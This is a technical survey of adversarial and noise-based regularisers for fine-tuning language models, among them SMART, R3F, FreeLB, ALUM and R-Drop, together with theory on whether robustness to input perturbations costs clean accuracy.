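Even with the same average penalty, random noise gives a less reliable training signal. In the two-class case, $G = aa^\top$, where $a$ points in the sensitive direction. The penalty for one draw is $(a^\top z)^2$, and its gradient with respect to $a$ is $2(a^\top z)\,z$. Averaged over many draws, this gradient points along $a$, so training on it reduces the sensitivity. For a single draw it points along $z$, and in 1,000 dimensions its random part is typically about 32 times as large as its useful part. Averaging over a batch and over many updates cancels much of the randomness, but the adversary doesn't have this problem.

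Miyato and colleagues compared the two approaches on image classifiers, using the one-way KL divergence and tuning each method on validation data. The test errors with fully labelled training data were as follows.

| Dataset | No penalty | Random perturbation | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |

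Random perturbations gave a little over half the gain of adversarial ones on MNIST and a little under half on CIFAR-10. The gap was much larger when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled digits and the rest unlabelled, the error was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with adversarial ones.

They then checked whether noisy gradients explained the gap. On MNIST, the relative variation of the penalty's gradient was up to three times as large with random perturbations as with adversarial ones. The random version still did worse after they averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations per update and tuned the penalty weight. They concluded that gradient noise alone could not explain the gap and that the form of the objective mattered a lot. They suspected that taking the maximum helps because it smooths the model where it is most sensitive.

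This result may not carry over to R3F, because that experiment used large perturbations. Each had length 2.0 in a space of 784 pixels, and a random vector of that length typically moves only about 0.07 along any one direction. Random noise therefore gives little information about what happens at a distance of 2.0 along the sensitive direction, and a larger weight can't make up for that. Under the small-perturbation formula, random noise would also need at least 87 times the adversarial weight to match the adversarial penalty (784 dimensions divided by at most nine non-zero eigenvalues). The best weight in the experiment was 7, against 1 for the adversarial version. R3F's noise is so small that the formula should be far more accurate, and it predicts little difference between random and adversarial perturbations on two-class tasks beyond scale and gradient noise.

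### Is the noise large enough to matter?

With $\sigma = 10^{-5}$, the noise may have no effect at all. For the short example sentence and invented slopes used earlier, the worst perturbation in SMART's cube gave a penalty of about $10^{-7}$, while R3F's expected penalty is about $10^{-10}$. Even with $\lambda = 5$, R3F's penalty adds about four billionths of the task loss. Real slopes would have to be thousands of times steeper for the noise to matter.

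Dropout may explain how R3F could still affect training. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned with a dropout rate of 0.1. R3F needs two forward passes, one on the clean embeddings and one on the noisy ones. If each pass draws its own random pattern of switched-off units, as it would in ordinary training code, the two predictions differ even when $z = 0$. If the different patterns shift the log-odds by 0.1, the penalty is about 0.0009, roughly ten million times the penalty from the noise.

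In that case R3F would mostly train the model to give consistent predictions under dropout, and the distribution of $z$ would hardly matter. Running R3F with $\sigma = 0$ while keeping both forward passes would test this, but Aghajanyan and colleagues report no such run. Without it, their comparison of R3F with SMART can't show that random noise in the embeddings is as good as an adversarial search, because dropout could dominate both penalties at SMART's published radius.

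### What the methods cost

Aghajanyan and colleagues measure computation in forward passes and count a backward pass as two. Standard fine-tuning needs one forward and one backward pass per update, for a total of 3. They put R3F and R4F at 4, because they add one forward pass. They put SMART and FreeLB at $3 + 3S$, where $S$ is the number of ascent steps, so a single step gives 6. By this count, R3F uses a third more computation than standard fine-tuning, and SMART with a single step uses twice as much.

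The figure of 4 looks too low, because the R3F penalty depends on both predictions and the gradient has to pass back through both copies of the computation. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, therefore count two effective backward passes for R3F. SMART's final update also compares two predictions, so its count should rise too.

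| Method (one ascent step where applicable) | Published cost | Cost with gradients through both predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 3 | 3 |
| R3F, R4F | 4 | 6 |
| SMART | 6 | 9 |
| FreeLB | 6 | 6 |

The FreeLB figure doesn't change, because FreeLB compares the perturbed prediction with the label and needs no second prediction. SMART's figure of 9 is slightly too high if the code skips the weight gradients during the ascent step. Under both counts, R3F needs two thirds of SMART's computation. But R3F needs about twice as much computation as standard fine-tuning.

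Razdaibiedina and colleagues timed seven methods on 13 datasets. R3F was the slowest, taking about 2.5 times as long as standard fine-tuning on average. It also used the most memory, which limited their batch size. Another method, which adds noise to the embeddings and trains on the labels, needs the same number of passes as R3F but took only 1.7 times as long as standard fine-tuning, so part of R3F's extra time may come from their implementation. They did not time SMART.

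### Representational collapse and how to measure it

Aghajanyan and colleagues define representational collapse as the degradation, during fine-tuning, of representations useful for many tasks. A sentiment classifier only has to detect whether a review is favourable. Fine-tuning may therefore discard information about grammar, topic or logical relations learned in pre-training, because keeping it does not lower the task loss. Collapse is related to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses the ability to do an earlier task as it learns a new one, but it concerns the usefulness of the representations across tasks, including those the model has not yet been trained on.

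Aghajanyan and colleagues measure collapse with probes, which test how well a simple classifier can do a different task using the fine-tuned model's representations. The distance between the old and new representations would be a poor measure, because adding the same constant vector to every representation changes all the distances but loses no information.

Their first experiment takes a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2, the GLUE task on film-review sentiment, freezes the encoder, and trains a single linear layer on top of it for each of six other GLUE tasks. Because the linear layer can do little processing of its own, it succeeds only if the information is already easy to read from the frozen representation. On every task, either R3F or R4F scored best and standard fine-tuning scored worst, with SMART in between.

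The second experiment trains a model on SST-2, QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?), QQP (are these two questions duplicates?) and RTE in sequence, starting each stage from the best model of the previous one. After each stage, the encoder is frozen and a new linear layer is trained for SST-2. The SST-2 score fell over the sequence with standard fine-tuning and changed much less with R4F. A further version, which goes through the same four tasks three times, also favours R4F. Both versions compare R4F only with standard fine-tuning, not with R3F or SMART.

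These results show differences between fine-tuning methods, but they are weak evidence of collapse itself. The first probe has no score for the original pre-trained model, so we can't tell how much information, if any, standard fine-tuning destroyed. The models in the first probe were all fine-tuned on one task, SST-2, and the second probe uses one arbitrary set of tasks in sequence. Aghajanyan and colleagues conclude that collapse explains why their methods score better than earlier ones, but the experiments establish only that better probe scores and better task scores occur together.

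### A later test with R3F as a baseline

Razdaibiedina and colleagues repeated the first kind of probe on a larger scale. Their own method, REPINA, penalises the loss of pre-trained information directly:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \min_{\phi \in \Phi}\sum_x \big\|f_{\text{pre}}(x) - \phi\big(f_{\text{fin}}(x)\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the frozen pre-trained encoder and $f_{\text{fin}}$ is the one being fine-tuned. The function $\phi$ is meant to reconstruct the old representation from the new one. In REPINA-I, $\phi$ is the identity function, so the penalty keeps the new representation close to the old. In REPINA-MLP, $\phi$ is a small neural network, so the representation can change as long as the network can recover the old one.

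They fine-tuned BERT-large on one of eight tasks, froze it and trained a linear layer for each of 12 other tasks. To measure how widely the representations spread, they also computed the geometric mean of the five largest eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between representations. This measure is near zero when all the representations lie close to a single line.

| Fine-tuning method | Mean probe score | Spread of representations |
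|---|---|---|
| R3F | 38.5 | 397 |
| Standard, with improved optimiser settings | 39.4 | 396 |
| Noisy embeddings with the label loss | 41.7 | 481 |
| Penalty on distance from pre-trained weights | 43.2 | 484 |
| Re-initialised top layers | 44.0 | 425 |
| REPINA-MLP | 47.1 | 463 |
| REPINA-I | 48.1 | 584 |

R3F had the lowest average probe score of the seven methods, and its representations spread no more widely than those from standard fine-tuning. It beat standard fine-tuning on three of the eight starting tasks. These results contradict the claim that R3F generally reduces collapse, but they are consistent with the form of its loss. The REPINA penalties and the penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights use the pre-trained model as a reference, while R3F penalises only sensitivity to noise, so a representation that is the same for every sentence would incur no penalty.

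Some of the low probe scores probably come from failed training runs rather than a gradual loss of information. After the model was fine-tuned on QQP with R3F, the linear layer scored 33.3 on IMDB, which is what a classifier gets by giving every review the same label. The spread of representations for R3F on QQP was 0.07, compared with about 110 for standard fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning shows the same signs of failure on RTE. Without these two starting tasks, the averages are 39.8 for R3F and 40.5 for standard fine-tuning, a difference too small to favour either method. R3F did make training more stable overall. Razdaibiedina and colleagues discarded 11% of its runs as failures in their main experiments, compared with 34% for standard fine-tuning.

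The study isn't a strict replication because it used BERT-large instead of RoBERTa, capped most of the large datasets at 10,000 examples, and used batches of one to four sentences. It also set the variance of R3F's noise to $10^{-5}$, whereas Aghajanyan and colleagues used that value for the standard deviation. This made the noise about 316 times larger and, by the small-perturbation formula, the penalty 100,000 times stronger for a given model. The eight starting tasks did not include SST-2, the only one in the original version of this probe. The closest was IMDB, which also consists of film reviews, and there R3F scored 44.5 and standard fine-tuning 45.2. R3F may still preserve more information in the original RoBERTa setting, but the broader test gives no reason to expect the same elsewhere.

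## How do FreeLB and other embedding-perturbation methods differ from SMART and R3F?

SMART adds its perturbation to the word embeddings, finds it with an ascent step, compares the perturbed prediction with the clean one, and restrains each update with a proximal term. R3F replaces the ascent step with random noise and drops the proximal term. Related methods from 2019 to 2022 differ in what they perturb, how they find the perturbation, whether they use the label, and how else they restrain the update.

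### How FreeLB finds its perturbation

FreeLB builds on projected gradient descent (PGD), the search that Mądry and colleagues used for images. Applied to embeddings, each ascent step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y),$$

where $\eta$ is the length of the step and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the ball. After $K$ steps, PGD updates the model using the loss at $x+\delta_K$. The search takes $K$ forward and backward passes, and the update takes one more.

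Each backward pass in the search could also give the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. PGD doesn't use this gradient, but FreeLB, introduced by Zhu and colleagues, does. For each batch, FreeLB works as follows.

1. Draw $\delta_0$ at random, with each of its $N$ numbers uniform between $-\epsilon/\sqrt N$ and $\epsilon/\sqrt N$.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass at the current $x+\delta_t$, and add $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to a running total.
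3. Take one PGD step on $\delta$, using the gradient from the same backward pass.
4. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, update the parameters once with the total.

FreeLB trains on the average loss at $\delta_0, \dots, \delta_{K-1}$, while PGD trains only on the loss at the final perturbation. This resembles training on a batch $K$ times as large, hence the name ("free large-batch"). FreeAT, an earlier method for images, also reused the gradients but updated the parameters after every ascent step, so each new perturbation relied on a gradient from an outdated model. FreeLB avoids this by updating the parameters only once, after all $K$ steps.

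Because step 2 comes before step 3, the last ascent step has no effect on training. Zhu and colleagues' best GLUE settings use $K = 2$ or $K = 3$. With $K=2$, half of the training signal comes from the random start and half from a point one ascent step away. This takes two forward and two backward passes, which matches the compute figure of 6 given earlier for FreeLB with one ascent step.

For small perturbations, we can work out how strongly each method regularises. Each ascent step raises the loss by about $\eta$ times the length of the loss gradient, and the random start adds nothing on average. As long as the perturbation stays inside the ball,

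$$\text{FreeLB} \approx L + \frac{\eta(K-1)}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2, \qquad \text{PGD} \approx L + \eta K\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2.$$

With the same $\eta$ and $K$, PGD's penalty is thus four times as heavy as FreeLB's for $K=2$ and three times for $K=3$. Zhu and colleagues used the same step size and number of steps for both methods, so some of FreeLB's advantage in their experiments may come from a milder penalty rather than a better search.

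FreeLB's perturbations are also much larger than SMART's published ones. Its $L_2$ radii on GLUE range from 0.15 to 0.6. For a 40-token input to RoBERTa-large, SMART's $L_\infty$ radius of $10^{-5}$ allows an $L_2$ length of at most 0.002. The invented slopes from the SMART example give a loss gradient of length 0.32, so FreeLB's settings for MNLI ($\eta = 0.1$, $K=2$) add about 0.016 to the loss, or 15% of the task loss. SMART's penalty is about $10^{-7}$. FreeLB's perturbations are therefore large enough to affect training even if the model is fairly smooth.

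### FreeLB's experiments

To compare FreeLB with PGD, Zhu and colleagues took the development examples that all the models classified correctly and ran a 2,000-step search around each one for the perturbation that most increased the loss. On RTE, the median increase was $5.1\times10^{-4}$ after standard fine-tuning, $4.7\times10^{-4}$ after PGD and $3.0\times10^{-4}$ after FreeLB. The ranking was the same on MRPC. On CoLA, a GLUE task on whether a sentence is grammatical, PGD did far worse than standard fine-tuning ($128\times10^{-4}$ against $6.1\times10^{-4}$), while FreeLB reached $1.4\times10^{-4}$. PGD's median loss on the clean CoLA examples was also over 80 times that of standard fine-tuning, which suggests that its penalty was too heavy there. The standard deviations across examples were roughly ten to several thousand times the medians, so the medians describe typical examples but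 are a poor guide to the most vulnerable ones.

FreeLB keeps the same dropout pattern for all $K$ passes on a batch. If the pattern changed between ascent steps, each step would attack a slightly different network, and the perturbation it found might not harm the next one. In the main ablation, with RoBERTa-large, keeping the pattern fixed raised the median score over five seeds from 87.1 to 88.1 on RTE, from 69.3 to 71.1 on CoLA and from 90.9 to 91.4 on MRPC. Only the CoLA difference is larger than the spread between seeds. Even with changing patterns, FreeLB scored above standard fine-tuning on all three tasks.

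Zhu and colleagues also tested YOPO, a method developed for images that adds extra ascent steps computed only through the network's first layers. These extra steps didn't help. With the total step length held equal, FreeLB scored higher on all three tasks.

### Comparing with the label or with the clean prediction

FreeLB and PGD compare the prediction on the perturbed input with the label, whereas SMART and R3F compare it with the prediction on the clean input. Suppose a classifier gives "The acting was good" a probability of 0.6 for "positive" everywhere in the perturbation ball. SMART's penalty is zero, but FreeLB's loss is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ at every point, so training keeps pushing the prediction towards "positive". FreeLB's loss can't be reduced just by making the model insensitive to its input, but the method depends more heavily on the label being right.

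Labels are less reliable in pre-training. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and the original word is often only one of several that would fit. If the hidden word in "The acting was good" is "good", then "superb" would also fit. A label-based adversarial loss would penalise predicting "superb" throughout the ball, while a smoothness penalty only requires the model to keep its distribution over possible words steady.

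Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, chose the label-free penalty for this reason. Their method, ALUM, applies SMART's smoothness penalty to pre-training as well as fine-tuning:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big) + \lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),f(x;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

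They set $\lambda = 10$ for pre-training and $\lambda = 1$ for fine-tuning, and found that pre-training benefits from the larger weight.

The radius, noise and ascent rate are the same as in SMART, but the published ascent step differs:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\big(\delta + \eta\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f(x;\theta), f(x+\delta;\theta))\big).$$

SMART's algorithm divides the gradient by its largest entry, but ALUM's algorithm and SMART's released code don't. Without this division, the step barely changes the initial noise unless the model is very steep, so in fine-tuning, ALUM as published may be closer to R3F than to an adversarial search. We can't say the same of pre-training, where the model chooses among thousands of words, without knowing how steep it is there. ALUM's algorithm keeps the projection that SMART's code omits, so its noise stays within $10^{-5}$.

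### Matching the perturbation to the token

All the methods so far use one radius for the whole input, although the lengths of embedding vectors differ between words and between models. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes a vector of length 1 by 10%, but a vector of length 4 by 2.5%. *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced a successor to BERT and RoBERTa, reports that these differences in length grow in models with billions of parameters and make adversarial training unstable.

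Its remedy, scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT), normalises the embeddings before it perturbs them. Where SMART evaluates the model at $x+\delta$, SiFT evaluates it at

$$\mathrm{norm}(x) + \delta.$$

The paper gives no formula for the normalisation but cites as its inspiration layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to have mean zero and variance one. If SiFT does this, every token's vector has about the same length, so a given $\delta$ has about the same size relative to each. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had already normalised embeddings in 2016, though for a different reason.

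The only ablation compares a 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa with and without SiFT. With SiFT, the average score on GLUE's development sets rose from 91.2 to 91.9. The largest gain, on RTE, was 2.6 points, or about seven sentence pairs. This comparison can't show whether the normalisation itself substantially improves results, as the DeBERTa paper says, because removing SiFT also removes the adversarial penalty. Testing that would require another run with the same penalty applied to unnormalised embeddings.

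Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, vary the size of the perturbation by token instead. They object that FreeLB starts each search from fresh noise, although the same word occurs in many sentences and may be vulnerable to similar perturbations in all of them. They also object that FreeLB limits only the total size of the perturbation, regardless of which words matter for the task.

Their token-aware method adds a second perturbation to FreeLB's, made up of one vector $v_i$ for each token. A table $V$ stores a vector for every word in the vocabulary. Each search starts from the stored vectors and writes its results back at the end. In between, the ascent step for token $i$ is

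$$v_i \leftarrow n_i\left(v_i + \eta\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}\right), \qquad n_i = \frac{\|v_i\|_2}{\max_j\|v_j\|_2},$$

where $g_i$ is the loss gradient for that token. A projection then limits the combined length of all the $v_i$. Despite the word "virtual" in the method's full name (token-aware virtual adversarial training), the loss uses the true label, as in FreeLB.

Li and Qiu want tokens with larger gradients to receive larger perturbations, but their formula doesn't quite do this, because it divides each gradient by its own length and scales the result by the size of the existing perturbation. Suppose two tokens start with perturbations of length 0.10 and 0.05, with $\eta = 0.1$ and gradients that point along the existing perturbations. After one step the lengths are 0.20 and 0.075, and after two they are 0.30 and about 0.066. The ratio grows from 2 to about 4.6 even if the two gradients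 are equally large. Because the table carries the vectors over to later batches, an early difference between two words can persist and grow.

Using BERT-base, Li and Qiu tested their method without the stored starting points, without the token-level scaling, and without both. On RTE, the full method scored 74.0, against 73.0 without the stored starting points, 72.5 without the scaling and 70.0 without both. On CoLA, the corresponding scores were 62.0, 60.3, 59.5 and 57.5. Both parts seem to help, but Li and Qiu report single scores with no spread across seeds, and one point on RTE is about three sentence pairs.

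They also added the finished table to BERT's embeddings before standard fine-tuning. The RTE score rose from 63.5 to 72.0, and tables learned on MRPC and CoLA raised it to 69.0 and 70.0. This is surprising, since the stored vectors are chosen to increase the loss. The table may contain useful information about words, as Li and Qiu suggest, but the baseline is weak. The R-Drop paper, described next, reports 68.2 for standard fine-tuning of BERT-base on RTE, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding whatever went wrong in the baseline run.

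### Using dropout as the perturbation

R-Drop leaves the embeddings unchanged. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, address a mismatch caused by dropout: training uses random parts of the network, while testing uses all of it. They pass each input through the model twice, with different dropout patterns, and penalise the difference between the two predictions $P_1$ and $P_2$:

$$-\log P_1(y\mid x) - \log P_2(y\mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2) + \mathrm{KL}(P_2\|P_1)\big].$$

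This is the symmetrised KL divergence that SMART and R3F use. Because the formula contains the task loss twice, a weight of $\alpha$ corresponds to $\lambda = \alpha/4$ in the notation used here. Liang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 on GLUE, equivalent to $\lambda$ between 0.025 and 0.25, which is much lower than SMART's 1 to 5.

FreeLB keeps the dropout mask fixed so that only the embeddings change, while R-Drop changes only the dropout mask.

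Liang and colleagues ran their ablations on German-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The baseline scored 34.64. R-Drop scored 36.05 with $\alpha = 1$, 37.25 with $\alpha = 5$ and 36.95 with $\alpha = 10$. A third pass through the model added almost nothing (37.30), and applying the penalty only every few updates made the results worse. Because R-Drop processes every input twice, they also trained a baseline with doubled batches. R-Drop still did much better, so its gain doesn't come simply from processing more inputs per update.

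R-Drop is also close to R3F with the noise set to zero, a setting the R3F experiments did not test, although R-Drop trains on the label in both passes. On news summarisation with BART, a pre-trained text-generation model, standard fine-tuning scored 44.16 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The published scores were 44.38 for R3F and 44.51 for R-Drop. The gap between R-Drop and R3F is too small to rank them, and the two papers differ in more than the noise, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that dropout produces much of R3F's benefit.

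### Adding noise inside the network

Layer-wise noise stability regularisation (LNSR) adds noise inside the network and measures its effect there too. The method was motivated by an experiment on pre-trained BERT in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (2021). The researchers added Gaussian noise to one layer's output, scaled to 5% of that output's norm, and found that the higher layers were still very sensitive to it. They took this as a sign that these representations may generalise poorly and make fine-tuning unstable.

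Their regulariser is meant to make each layer smoother. In outline, a penalty of this kind adds noise $z$ to the output $h_b$ of layer $b$ and sums the squared changes in the layers above it:

$$\sum_{r>b}\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_z\big\|h_r(h_b+z)-h_r(h_b)\big\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \sigma^2\sum_{r>b}\lambda_r\,\|J_r\|_F^2.$$

The approximation holds for small noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. $J_r$ is the matrix of derivatives of layer $r$'s output with respect to layer $b$'s, and $\|J_r\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. A penalty on squared derivatives is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a classical way to favour smooth functions. The 2021 paper proves that its regulariser is a special case of Tikhonov regularisation and argues that it is more stable than adding noise to the input. An extended version, *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability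 Regularization* (2022), offers a choice between standard Gaussian noise and "in-manifold" noise, whose name suggests that it stays close to the representations of real text.

R3F penalises changes in the representation only if they affect the output. A penalty on hidden layers also covers changes that don't affect the output, so it constrains the representation much more tightly, and shrinking the classification head's weights doesn't reduce the penalty.

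### What else restrains the update

SMART's proximal term has no close equivalent in the later methods. Liu and colleagues left it out of ALUM because it can take a lot of training time. They found it was largely unnecessary if they trained with the standard objective first and added the smoothness penalty later. In their BERT experiment, they applied the penalty only in the second half of one million pre-training steps.

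"Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models" tested whether ALUM's gain came from extra computation by training a standard BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long as training ALUM. After standard fine-tuning on SQuAD v1.1, a question-answering dataset, the original BERT scored 88.5 F1, the longer-trained one 89.6 and the ALUM model 90.8. On MNLI, they scored 84.5, 85.0 and 85.8. Longer training explains about half of the gain on SQuAD and two fifths of the gain on MNLI. The rest comes from the penalty, but the experiment didn't include a version with only random noise, so we can't tell whether the ascent step contributes.

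The table compares the methods on the four choices. Its entries for SMART and ALUM follow their papers, not the released SMART code, which behaves differently.

| Method | What it perturbs | How it finds the perturbation | What it compares the perturbed result with | Other restraint on the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Word embeddings | Noise, then one normalised ascent step | Clean prediction | Proximal term |
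| R3F | Word embeddings | Random noise | Clean prediction | None (R4F also normalises the head) |
| PGD | Word embeddings | $K$ ascent steps; trains at the last point | Label | None |
| FreeLB | Word embeddings | $K$ ascent steps; trains at every point except the last | Label | None |
| ALUM | Word embeddings | Noise, then one ascent step without normalising the gradient | Clean prediction | Standard training before the penalty starts |
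| SiFT | Normalised word embeddings | Adversarial search, as a variant of SMART's | Clean prediction | None |
| Token-aware training | Word embeddings, with a separate vector for each token | Ascent steps from stored starting points | Label | None |
| R-Drop | Hidden units | Random dropout | Prediction under another dropout pattern | None |
| LNSR | Output of a layer | Random noise | Clean outputs of higher layers | None |

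## Why might robustness cost clean accuracy?

A classifier can label a sentence correctly but mislabel points close to it in embedding space. Adversarial regularisers encourage the model to assign the same label throughout that neighbourhood, which can also change the label it gives the sentence itself. The theory of when this lowers clean accuracy comes almost entirely from image classification. But much of it applies to SMART, because SMART's smoothness penalty has the same form as the one in TRADES, the image defence mentioned earlier.

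### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES. They start from a classifier's robust error, the share of inputs for which at least one point in the perturbation ball gets the wrong prediction, and split it into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model gets wrong, or one minus clean accuracy. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that the model gets right but would get wrong under some perturbation within the radius. If a classifier gets 8 sentences in 100 wrong and an attacker can make it misclassify another 12, its robust error is 20%.

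Reducing a classifier's natural error, meaning its error on clean inputs, can increase the additional error that perturbations cause. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can always move an input into a strip with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no perturbation changes its answer, so its robust error is 50%.

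To trade the two errors off, TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda_T}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

*THAT* (2021), a paper on a later image defence, explains that the second term is a KL divergence on tasks with several classes. Adding the divergence in the other direction and writing $\lambda$ for $1/\lambda_T$ gives SMART's smoothness penalty. A large $\lambda_T$ therefore means a weak penalty, the opposite of SMART's convention.

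For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a related objective limits the robust error, because their two-class penalty is at least 1 whenever a perturbation flips the prediction. The KL divergence doesn't have this property. A perturbation that lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the answer, but the symmetrised divergence is only 0.0016. In the earlier example, the drop from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves the answer unchanged, but the divergence is 0.081, about 50 times as large. SMART's penalty is therefore a rough substitute for the boundary error, and most of it can come from sentences that are not at risk of being misclassified.

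### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03, so each is almost useless by itself.

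The average of the weak features has mean $3y/\sqrt d$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06, can move that mean to three standard deviations on the wrong side, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so the same shift barely affects it, and a rule that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy against any attack with a radius below 1.

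No way of combining the features removes the conflict. Once the attacker has shifted the weak features, an example whose strong feature is right is indistinguishable from a clean example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The first case covers 95% of attacked examples and the second covers 5% of clean ones. A classifier must give both the same label, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%. More training data can't raise this limit, because it comes from the data distribution.

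The conflict depends on the radius, which is how far the attacker can shift each feature. At a radius of $0.1\eta$, the averaging rule still gets 99.65% right, and it stays above 95% up to about $0.45\eta$. Below that radius, it is both more accurate and more robust than the strong feature alone.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the $L_\infty$ distance from each test image to the nearest training image of a different class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.220, while the usual attack radius is 0.031. If examples of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a rule that picks the nearest class is correct everywhere within $r$ of every example. The classes in the Tsipras task overlap,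 so this guarantee doesn't apply there. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods.

They acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution. This is a serious limitation, because a sample from the Tsipras task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two random examples almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the attack radius of 0.06. Sampled points in high dimensions can therefore be far apart even when no classifier is both accurate and robust on new data.

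In training experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks reached 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images but only 83.5% on the test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for standard training. Much of the drop in clean accuracy therefore appeared as overfitting. Adding dropout to TRADES on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, raised clean accuracy from 91.8% to 93.5% and robust accuracy from 58.1% to 63.2%. Standard training with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%. BERT-type models are usually fine-tuned with dropout already, so this remedy may help them little.

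Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, also attribute the trade-off to limited data. They show that adding correctly labelled perturbed examples can raise the clean error even when a perfect and robust rule exists. Suppose the true weights on two inputs are (1, 0), and the training data give no information about either weight. A learner that chooses the smallest weights consistent with the data sets both to 0. Now add one example with inputs (1, 1) and the correct target, 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0.5, 0.5), which improves the first weight and worsens the second. If both inputs average zero and the second has more than three times the variance of the first, the squared error on new data rises. With enough varied examples, the data would determine both weights and the problem would disappear.

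On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-error gap between adversarial and standard training shrank as the training set grew. They also tested robust self-training, in which a standard model labels unlabelled inputs and the robust model learns to match those labels. They prove that this removes the increase in clean error in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training alone. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that robust self-training mostly removed the increase in clean error in a small curve-fitting problem.

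Tsipras and colleagues observed a different trend with sample size, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Both trends are possible because more data reduces the overfitting that a robust objective might correct, but also helps the robust model learn. The net effect depends on which changes faster.

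Whether the trade-off is unavoidable remains disputed. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes it as hard to handle and links it to the features a model learns. Maloyan similarly argues that a language model that is less sensitive to its input captures fewer of the fine distinctions that high accuracy requires. The Tsipras task proves that the conflict can be unavoidable, but the work on limited data shows that an observed loss of accuracy may be avoidable. For a particular text task, this depends on how much of the useful information lies in features that a perturbation of the chosen radius can override.

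### What the radius and the weight do

A variation on the Tsipras task shows how a small radius can raise clean accuracy. Take a linear classifier with score $w^\top x$, which answers "positive" when the score is above zero. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, shifting every feature by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Suppose training maximises the average worst-case value of $y\,w^\top x$ while holding the length of $w$ fixed. The weight on each feature is then proportional to

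$$\operatorname{sign}(m_i)\,\max(|m_i|-\epsilon,\,0),$$

where $m_i$ is the average of $y x_i$ over the training examples and measures how well the feature agrees with the label. Any feature with $|m_i|$ below $\epsilon$ gets no weight.

Suppose the task has the strong feature, 900 weak features with $\eta = 0.1$, and 100,000 irrelevant features with mean zero. With 2,500 training examples, the irrelevant features' values of $m_i$ vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each irrelevant feature has little influence, but together they add a lot of noise to the score. The approximate clean accuracies on new data are as follows.

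| Radius $\epsilon$ | 2,500 training examples | 250,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 92% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.15 | 95% | 95% |

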